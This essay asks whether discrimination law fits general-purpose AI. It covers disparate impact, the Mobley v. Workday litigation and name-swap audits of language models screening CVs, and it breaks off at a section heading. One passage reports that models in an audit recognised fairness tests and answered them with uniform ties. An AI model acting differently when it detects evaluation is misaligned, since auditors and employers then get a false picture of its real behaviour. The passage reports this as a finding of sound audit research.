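# Does discrimination law built on protected attributes fit harms from general-purpose AI models?

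## How discrimination law works and what general-purpose models change

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords, shops and public bodies to treat people worse because of certain traits, or to apply rules that disproportionately disadvantage people with those traits without good reason. The United States passed most of its discrimination laws between 1964 and 1990, one field at a time. The European Union uses directives, which are laws that each member state must write into its own legislation. Legislators in both places wrote for a world in which people, or simple tests that people had chosen, decided who got a job or a loan.

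General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, came later. A company trains such a model on broad data, and others can put it to many uses the company never specified. The same model can rank job applicants, draw a picture of a doctor, advise a tenant and write a joke. Some of these outputs determine whether a person gets something, such as a job, but most do not. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how far discrimination law, which is organised around decisions and listed traits, can deal with both kinds of output.

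### The parts of a claim

Suppose a woman applies to manage a warehouse and the firm rejects her. To win a discrimination claim, she needs five elements. The first is a protected attribute, which is a trait that a statute forbids as a ground for worse treatment (here, her sex). The others are a field that the statute covers (employment), a decision or practice to complain of (the rejection), a comparison (how the firm treated men with similar records) and a responsible party whom the statute binds (the firm). If any element is missing, the claim fails, however unfair the treatment was. If she has all five, the firm can still offer a justification.

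Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It applies to employers, employment agencies, trade unions and training programmes. Separate statutes cover age and disability, and others cover fields outside work, such as the Fair Housing Act of 1968 for housing and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 for lending. An employer who rejects people for their taste in music may be liable only if that taste is a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are associated.

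The EU's directives also protect different attributes in different areas. The race directive covers work, education, and goods and services, including housing. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. A hotel that turns away a guest for being old therefore breaks no EU directive, though it may well break national law.

### Treating someone worse because of a trait

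In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. In an employment case, the claimant has to show why the employer acted, which usually requires evidence of intent, such as a remark, a pattern of behavior, or a stated reason that is not credible. Since 1991, a claimant under Title VII has only had to show that the attribute was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision.

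Employers have only narrow defences to a charge of intentional discrimination. They may select by religion, sex or national origin where the job truly requires it, but never by race, and they cannot plead business necessity. Under the statute reproduced in *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, claimants who prove intent can seek compensatory and punitive damages, but those who can show only unequal results cannot. For most claims other than race, Congress capped these damages at $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the size of the employer.

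The nearest European term is direct discrimination. An employer discriminates directly if, for example, it treats a woman less favourably, on the ground of her sex, than it treats or would treat a man in a comparable situation. She does not have to prove a motive. Unless the case concerns age, the employer can then avoid liability only through the exceptions written into the directives.

Neither category fits software well. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, note that people often take the ban on disparate treatment to mean that a system should not use race or sex as an input. Removing those inputs is easy but may change little, because so many others carry the same information. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, argue that a system has no intentions, and that an opaque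 one gives a court little evidence of what the people who built or bought it intended. They conclude that the test of intent becomes unworkable for AI, which leaves the law to rely mostly on rules about results.

### Unequal results without intent

Disparate impact is the US legal term for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The doctrine is the best-known example of an effects test, which lets courts find discrimination from unequal results without proof of intent. It arose from a dispute at a power station in North Carolina.

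Until 1965, the Duke Power Company openly kept its Black employees at the Dan River plant in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Since 1955, it had required a high school diploma from anyone starting work elsewhere in the plant. When the company ended this segregation, it extended the diploma rule to people who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted any of the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

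In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the workers without a dissent, although it did not dispute the Court of Appeals' finding that the company had no intention to discriminate. White employees without the required diploma were doing the work well and winning promotion. The company had not seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance; a vice-president testified that management thought the requirements would generally improve the workforce. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Civil Rights Act covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the touchstone is business necessity.

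Congress did not write disparate impact into the 1964 text of Title VII. It added the doctrine in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after the Supreme Court weakened it in *Wards Cove* (1989), and a disparate-impact claim under Title VII now has three steps.

First, the claimant has to identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparate impact on a listed group. If she can show that the parts of the employer's process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress did not write this exception with neural networks in mind, but it could help a claimant when nobody can separate the parts of the tool she is challenging.

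The burden then shifts to the employer to justify the practice by showing that it is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. At the third step, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

The statute does not require employers to hire in proportion to the population, and it bars them from adjusting test scores or setting different pass marks by race or sex. An employer who finds a gap between groups' results can look for a better test.

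At Duke Power the diploma and the tests were exclusionary and, on the evidence, useless, so the company stood to lose very little by dropping them. Banks and colleagues expect AI models to be harder to give up, because a model may predict well partly by picking up inequalities associated with race. Accuracy and disparity can then rise together, and the model's user can cite the accuracy to justify the disparity. Disparity can also be measured in more than one way. A model that selects each group at the same rate typically cannot also make errors at the same rate for each group, and the doctrine gives judges little help in choosing between the two. It is unclear how often fairness and effectiveness conflict in practice; the same essay cites a study of models used in public policy in which the trade-off was negligible.

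Europe's nearest term is indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant shows that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Courts consider less discriminatory alternatives as part of the necessity test rather than as a separate step, since a rule is hardly necessary if a milder one would achieve the same aim.

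### The four-fifths rule

The 1991 Act does not specify how large the disparity must be. Since 1978, US enforcement agencies have used a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take a test, and 60 from A and 40 from B pass. Group B's pass rate divided by group A's is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. That is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally see adverse impact. Group B would have needed 48 passes to reach 0.8.

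This shows only that there is a gap worth explaining. It is not evidence of intent, and it does not make the test unlawful, because the employer may still prove that the test measures something the job requires. The ratio is also not a test of statistical significance. If every applicant had a 50 percent chance of passing, a gap of 20 or more passes between two groups of 100 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. With ten applicants in each group, six passes against four gives the same ratio of 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The guidelines allow for this by saying that agencies may disregard a gap based on small numbers.

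A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact either. If 99% of one group and 90% of another pass, the ratio is 0.91, but members of the second group fail ten times as often. The agencies can treat smaller gaps as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant. The guidelines also don't cover age or disability.

An employer can be liable for a biased early stage of selection even if its final results are balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the employer had promoted 13.5% of its white candidates and a larger share of its Black candidates. It argued that this was a complete defence to a complaint about its promotion exam, but the Supreme Court disagreed. A firm that uses software to make the first cut should expect courts to reject the same defence if it points to the mix of people it eventually hired.

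The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing Title VII requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. The guidelines themselves may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called them unconstitutional, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC plans to rescind its part of them.

### Closed lists and open lists

Title VII and the EU directives have closed lists of protected attributes. Judges may read "sex" or "race" generously but cannot add an attribute. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, has an open list. It forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, language, religion and several others, "or other status", so courts can consider grounds the list does not name.

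Article 14's open list has limited reach. A claimant can use it only where the facts fall within the ambit of another Convention right, such as respect for private life, although she need not prove a breach of that right. The Convention also binds states, so she cannot use it to sue a company directly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list too, but it is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. The texts that can most easily cover an unfamiliar group therefore bear less directly on the firms that build and use AI models than ordinary discrimination statutes do, which is one reason for current proposals to open the lists in those statutes.

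### From a score to a general-purpose model

A credit-scoring model is a single-purpose system. It turns a fixed set of inputs into one number, which a lender uses to decide on a loan. An auditor can collect the scores for two groups, apply the lender's cut-off and calculate the ratio of their approval rates. Much of the technical research on fairness developed around such systems.

Zollo and colleagues explain that the same method works poorly with generative models, which produce text or images, partly because the output is open-ended. A recruiter may ask a model only to summarise CVs, not to score them. If the summaries of women's CVs are slightly less enthusiastic, there are no passes and fails to count, and the harm depends on what the recruiter does after reading them. The researchers argue that a model can perform equally well for every group on a standard fairness measure and still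 lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones.

A general-purpose model also has no fixed use. The *Griggs* court wanted tests to "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract", and one of Duke Power's two tests failed that standard because its makers offered it as a measure of general intelligence. A general-purpose model raises the same problem on a larger scale, because its developer cannot know whether a customer will use it to pick welders or plan holidays, and a good result on a broad benchmark doesn't prove that it picks welders well.

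A model usually passes through several companies before it affects anyone. For example, one firm trains the model, another builds a recruitment product on it, and an employer buys the product. The employer is the deployer, meaning the company that uses the system on people, and its staff may change the product's instructions or settings. US civil rights law has traditionally held the deployer responsible because it makes the decision, although some recent rulings suggest that developers may be liable too.

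The last difference is that answers vary. A language model writes by sampling one word fragment at a time from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments. The same question about the same CV can therefore get different answers, and a small change in wording can also change the answer, so a tester who asks only once learns very little. Zollo and colleagues add that results from a single exchange may not hold over a long conversation, and that a user who changes the sampling settings can change how fairly the model behaves. They warn of "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking), in which a firm, perhaps unintentionally, settles on a test that its system passes even though the system discriminates in use.

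Discrimination law still applies to general-purpose models. Zollo and colleagues see no obstacle to applying existing disparate impact law when an employer uses a language model to read CVs and choose whom to interview. The model's output is then used as a score would be, and the harm is allocative, meaning that someone loses or does not receive a job, loan, home, service or other opportunity.

The other kind is representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted, described, ranked or left out, whether or not anyone loses an opportunity. Examples include an image generator that draws very few women when a user asks for doctors or lawyers, and a chatbot that produces insults about a religious minority. A woman who sees the pictures has a protected attribute, but nobody has refused her anything in a field that the statutes cover, so she has no claim unless another body of law applies,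 such as the law on harassment or hate speech. The two kinds of harm can occur together, as when an applicant misses out on an interview because of a less enthusiastic summary of their CV.

### Five questions for any case

Models that sort people along hundreds or thousands of dimensions can disadvantage groups that nobody defined in advance. Banks and colleagues repeat the example of people who prefer the same web browser. Some of these groups correlate closely with race, but others don't correspond to anything on a list of protected attributes.

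When a model only gave advice, or described or depicted people, a claimant has to identify a decision in which someone with power over a job, a loan or a home acted on the model's output.

The workers at Duke Power could compare themselves with white colleagues at the same plant, but a person talking to a chatbot sees only her own conversation and doesn't know what the chatbot would have told someone else.

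Responsibility for a discriminatory harm could fall on the model's developer, the firm that built a product on the model, the deployer, or sometimes the user who wrote the prompt. Each can blame the others, and a statute that covers employers or lenders may not cover all of them.

In 1971, census tables and a personnel file could supply much of the evidence needed to prove discrimination. A rejected applicant today may not know that a model processed her application, and the companies she would have to sue usually hold the records showing how the model's outputs affected other applicants.

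## The Workday lawsuit: screening software under employment discrimination law

*Mobley v. Workday* was filed in a federal court in California in February 2023. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes it as the first proposed class action to target AI screening software broadly. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. As of December 2026, no court has found that its tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled on whether the applicants may sue Workday, under which statutes, and in how large a group. For most of those rulings, she had to assume that the applicants' allegations were true.

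In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin summarised the original claims. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. Another company rejected him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Many employers also made him take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he argued that people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests.

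### A vendor as its customers' agent

Mobley sued under Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. These statutes bind employers and employment agencies. Workday said it was only a software vendor and therefore neither.

Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency. Such an agency finds workers for employers, or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself before he reached Workday's platform. But all three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that an outside firm becomes an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Lin ruled in July 2024 that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's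 customers delegated them to its software.

Workday replied that the word "agent" makes employers liable only for what their agents do. It relied on a 1993 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that employees cannot sue individual supervisors as agents. Lin thought the reasons for that decision didn't apply to Workday, which is not an individual with limited resources and does not work under its customers' close control. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that supplies a tool knowing it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but doesn't tell the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the screening. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable in that situation unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

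The judge also refused to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, an appeals court had held an outside administrator liable, as the employer's agent, for calculating pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Her ruling does not cover every vendor. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The provider of the email service used to send the rejections is not an agent either.

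Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of disparate impact. She accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly infer Mobley's race and age from his Morehouse degree and his graduation in 1995, but he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended them to discriminate. Knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not establish intent. The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The federal government has since turned against disparate impact claims.

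### One policy across many employers

The age statute allows collective actions, in which "similarly situated" claimants join a single suit by opting in. In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over, which meant only that the plaintiffs could notify others and invite them to join. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises employers, described the standard at this stage as low but believed the decision was the first of its kind for AI in hiring.

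Four other people over forty had joined Mobley by then. Each had sent hundreds of applications and received almost nothing but rejections. But they had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs at different companies. Workday's customers could also switch its AI features on or off, so Lin had to decide what the applicants had in common.

Lin's answer, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), was Workday's recommendation system. One part of it, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages people over forty has one answer for the whole group, even if some employers pay more attention to the ratings than others.

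Workday objected that the group had no members because the company doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". She wrote that an applicant whom the software rates "low" could count as having been refused a recommendation, even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself.

Workday also argued that a tool whose effects vary between employers is not a single policy. Lin replied that effects vary in nearly every large disparate impact case. Some regions of a national company may show no disparity, but claimants can still use statistics to prove the net effect of a company-wide policy. But she excluded applicants whom the software had sorted only by criteria that the employer alone had chosen, because Workday's product would then be no different from the spreadsheet.

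Third, the company objected that some of the applicants were unqualified for some of the jobs, and that some had received interviews or offers. Lin reasoned that the injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant who wants the court to stop the practice does not have to show that they would have got the job. The applicant's qualifications could matter later if they ask for damages.

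Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue, and that a notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to join the lawsuit. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026, Workday argued that the age statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two other federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had already held this, and Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants. A district court in California had ruled the opposite way in 2017, but Workday said that ruling was no longer valid after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous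 statutes.

Lin rejected the argument on 6 March, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She reasoned that the Supreme Court had declined to give much weight to failed bills in similar cases, that the 2017 ruling had not depended on deference, and that judges may still follow an agency's view they find persuasive, as she found the EEOC's. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a membership organisation for older Americans, had argued more simply that the statute protects "any individual", which includes an applicant, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). For now, a 55-year-old applicant rejected by a screening tool can bring this claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago or Atlanta, where the other two appeals courts sit.

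The plaintiffs had also added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the state's law doesn't apply when it screens people who live elsewhere for jobs elsewhere. At a hearing in June, Lin called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. On 22 June she let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools at its California headquarters. HR Dive noted that the company had not disputed this.

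In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain another reason the same ruling matters to vendors. Workday had argued that, under California law, it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin followed a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, so applicants would not have to prove a case against each employer first.

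Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, to proceed. The claim had been dismissed in March because the complaint did not describe how the software could discriminate against people with physical disabilities. The amended complaint alleged that hiring algorithms can detect medical leave, or work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and use them as proxies for illness. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over forty and people with disabilities remain.

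Workday denies all the claims. It says its AI tools make no hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, and that it tests them rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Law360 reported that the plaintiffs will not see the test data because the court has ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it.

In its latest filings, on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for class actions, which would cover applicants who have not opted in. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. It adds that for most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective, there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. Workday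 also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, nobody has yet produced the central statistic for the age claim, though Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages.

The company also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This point is weaker than it looks, because people joined the case over repeated rejections and would be expected to report many from both groups of employers. It would be more useful to compare outcomes for all applicants and see whether the gap between older and younger ones is wider where the features are on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

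### Why the claim fits the statutes

Mobley's case has come this far because it resembles *Griggs*. The protected attributes at issue are on the statutory lists, and Congress had decisions like job rejections in mind. The same vendor's software allegedly sorted applicants repeatedly, which gives the court a practice to examine. The results can also be counted, at least in principle, because Workday hosts the applications and can find the rating that Candidate Skills Match gave each person.

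Claimants can prove a disparity much more easily when they can treat the tool as one practice across employers. Suppose a model passes 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants at every employer that uses it. An employer with 50 applicants from each group would pass 25 and 19, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Across 100 such employers, the model would pass 2,500 and 1,900, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. A claimant who has to sue one employer at a time may never be able to prove a disparity that is obvious in the vendor's records.

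### If the employer uses a chatbot

Suppose a manager pastes 40 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five. On Lin's reasoning, the chatbot is closer to Workday's tools than to a spreadsheet. The manager has given it no rule to apply, so its output determines what "best" means, and 35 people may lose their chance of an interview. If the manager had asked it to remove everyone without a forklift licence, it would have applied the employer's own criterion, as a spreadsheet does. The same product can therefore fall on either side of Lin's distinction, depending on the prompt.

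It is harder to call the chatbot's developer an agent. Workday sells a hiring product, and its website promised to speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. An employer that pays for a general chatbot has not obviously delegated hiring to the developer, who may not know that anyone is using the model to hire. Agency also usually depends on an understanding between two parties that one will act for the other. Lin's hypothetical doesn't help much either, since it involved a vendor that knew what its tool was doing and an employer that did not, whereas with a chatbot probably neither knows.

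A claimant could reply that Lin focused on the software's function and gave little weight to its form, and that a developer should not escape liability by selling a general-purpose tool. But the orders in *Mobley* give more support to the developer, unless it markets the model for recruitment or adds a screening feature. The employer could be liable either way, even if it did not know about the bias.

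A firm that builds a recruitment product on another company's general-purpose model is in much the same position as Workday. Lin has not had to decide whether the company that supplied the model would also be an agent. Colorado has tried to settle such questions with a statute that divides fault between developer and deployer.

A common practice is also hard to identify. An employer that runs every application through one saved prompt has a practice that a court can examine. If each manager improvises prompts, the case begins to look like *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion. Lin cited the same decision for the opposite situation, since the Court also said that a biased test given to all applicants could support a class action. A chatbot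 with improvised prompts resembles both situations, because the same model screens every applicant but its instructions vary by manager.

Employers that use the same chatbot to screen applicants have only the model in common. Lin accepted at the outset that Workday's tools could share a discriminatory component even though they varied with each customer's preferences. Claimants could make the same argument about a model's weights, the numbers set in training that are used to process every customer's prompt. They would have to show that the bias persists when the prompt changes, perhaps with experiments on models that read CVs. The developer could object more strongly than Workday that its product varies by customer, because its customers write the whole task rather than just adjust settings. If Lin accepts Workday's argument in March, it will be very hard to bring a nationwide case against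 a chatbot developer.

Records would be another problem. Workday can see which customers have switched on its AI features, but a chatbot's developer may have millions of conversations, a few of them containing CVs, and no record of whom the employer went on to interview.

### Two other suits

Few lawsuits have been brought over AI hiring tools so far. Experts told Reuters that this may be partly because suing over new technology is complex. In *Does v. Meta Platforms*, 26 unnamed plaintiffs sued Facebook's owner in the same federal district on 13 July 2026. Banks and colleagues cite both this case and *Mobley* as workplace discrimination suits over employers' use of AI. When a company uses AI on its own workers or applicants, they can sue it as an employer without relying on the agency theory.

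The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* rely on credit-reporting law rather than discrimination law. Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job candidates. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs say that the company gathered personal information from unverified third-party sources and used AI to build reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, rating them by "likelihood of success". In the United States, credit-reporting law also covers background reports for employers. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

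The plaintiffs therefore don't have to rely on a protected attribute, a comparison group or statistics, but they must establish that Eightfold's rankings count as reports of this kind. A win would help applicants find out that software had ranked them and correct mistakes in their files, but it would not stop an employer from using an accurate, properly disclosed ranking that puts most older applicants at the bottom.

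## Testing language models for hiring bias by swapping names

One company's hiring records reflect both the model and the company's instructions to it, so a claimant who says the model is biased whatever the employer's prompt needs an experiment. Most researchers use a paired test, which changes only a signal of identity, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious job applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

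### How a paired test works

The researcher makes two copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name. She gives each copy to the model with the same job posting and the same instruction, such as to score the applicant out of 100 or decide whether to offer an interview. She repeats this with many CVs and names so that one unusual name doesn't skew the result, and may run each copy more than once because the model's answers vary. She then calculates the difference between the two copies' results in each pair and averages it across all pairs.

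That average can hide a large difference in who gets interviewed. Suppose a model scores 100 CVs, each under a white-sounding and a Black-sounding name. Under the white-sounding names, 40 CVs score 80 and the other 60 score 70. Under the Black-sounding names, ten of the 40 better CVs score 75 instead of 80, and nothing else changes. The averages are 74.0 and 73.5, a difference of half a point on a 100-point scale. But an employer that interviews everyone with 80 or more would invite 40 people under the white-sounding names and 30 under the Black-sounding ones. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

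The scores in this example are multiples of five because GPT-3.5 gave those most often when An, Huang and colleagues tested it in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). Many applicants then score exactly at a round-numbered cut-off, where a small change in score decides the outcome.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher looks only at pairs in which the two copies got different decisions. The example has ten such pairs, and all ten went against the Black-sounding name. If names made no difference, each would be like a coin toss, and ten tosses land the same way about once in 500 attempts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this reasoning to 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, of which 953 favoured the white-sounding name and 443 the Black-sounding one. The difference of 510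 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43. The four pairs from each job posting were likely to resemble one another, so the researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole postings rather than single pairs.

A paired test holds the CV fixed and changes only the name, so it does not measure disparate impact. A disparate impact claim compares the people who actually applied, whose CVs differ. A model that marks down career breaks would give identical CVs the same score under any name, but it would still reject more women because more women take them. If changing the name does change the result, that is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, though it doesn't show that anyone intended it.

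### Results that point in different directions

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe an experiment they first published in 2024. They used three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure their similarity. They put names on 554 CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each description. White-sounding names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-sounding names in 8.6%. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9% and worse in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

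These percentages are shares of tests, not of candidates, so they don't show how large the gaps were. To mirror the US population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names. Some of the gap may therefore come from how often a name appeared in the models' training data rather than from its association with race.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, in *What's in a Name?* (2024), also found a disadvantage for minorities and women. They asked models for advice about named people, and names associated with Black women got the worst outcomes across 42 prompt templates. But Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025, first released in 2024), found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, the later stage of training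 in which developers try to correct a model's biases, among other things.

An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 CVs they had generated for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn education, experience and skills. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own account of the version published in PNAS Nexus, adds results for four more models. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower ones.

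An auditor who looked only at race could have missed the disadvantage for Black men. When An and colleagues pooled men and women, Black candidates scored just 0.07 points below white candidates, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. The disadvantage for Black men is also too small to violate the four-fifths rule. If white men pass at 35% and Black men at 33.6%, the ratio is 0.96. Showing that a difference of this size was not due to chance would take a very large set of records, such as a vendor's.

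Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to decide, yes or no, whether to interview candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of them favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, which would fit the suspicion about post-training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

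The newest tests have mostly found no significant differences between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They planned 36 comparisons between racial or gender groups. One or two would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and none was significant after the correction. The shares of Black and white applicants shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points. To test their method, the researchers also planted artificial biases in some of the data. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so it could have missed a slight bias in the models.

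Yet Keita and colleagues, testing older models in November 2026, found a consistent advantage for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary under every prompt, by 1% to 2.8%. The test changed more than names, because the male versions also included phrases such as "technical lead" where the female versions had phrases such as "people manager". When they gave both versions the same phrases, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models with a prompt describing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four with a prompt describing a senior HR expert.

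### Why the studies disagree

The age of the model explains only some of this. GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model Gao and colleagues tested, favoured men in their study but women in An and colleagues' study. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but they also asked for different kinds of answer: one asked for a yes or no, the other for a score out of 100.

A single model can favour a group on one question and not on another. An employer might use a model that selects slightly more women for interviews but then suggests lower pay for them. Title VII covers both decisions, and the advantage in interviews would not cancel out the disadvantage in pay.

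The format of the test also affects the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applicants, being listed first helped at least as much as any difference of race or gender that they measured. Position in a list is not a protected attribute, but if an employer uploads CVs in alphabetical order, the advantage goes to people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and surnames are not spread evenly across ethnic groups.

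Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The models in this experiment declared a tie every time they were shown four CVs that differed only in name. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also declared a tie every time the CVs differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on CVs of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test unless a multiple-choice question suggested it.

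An experiment on one model and prompt is therefore weak evidence in court about another employer's use, even of the same model. That hurts claimants who want to treat a chatbot as a single practice across many employers, because its developer can cite a study with contrary results. If a court orders the companies to provide access, a claimant would do better to test the product as the employer configured it, with the employer's own prompt. Title VII covers bias in either direction, since it protects white people and men as well.

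### Realistic prompts, and a repair inside the model

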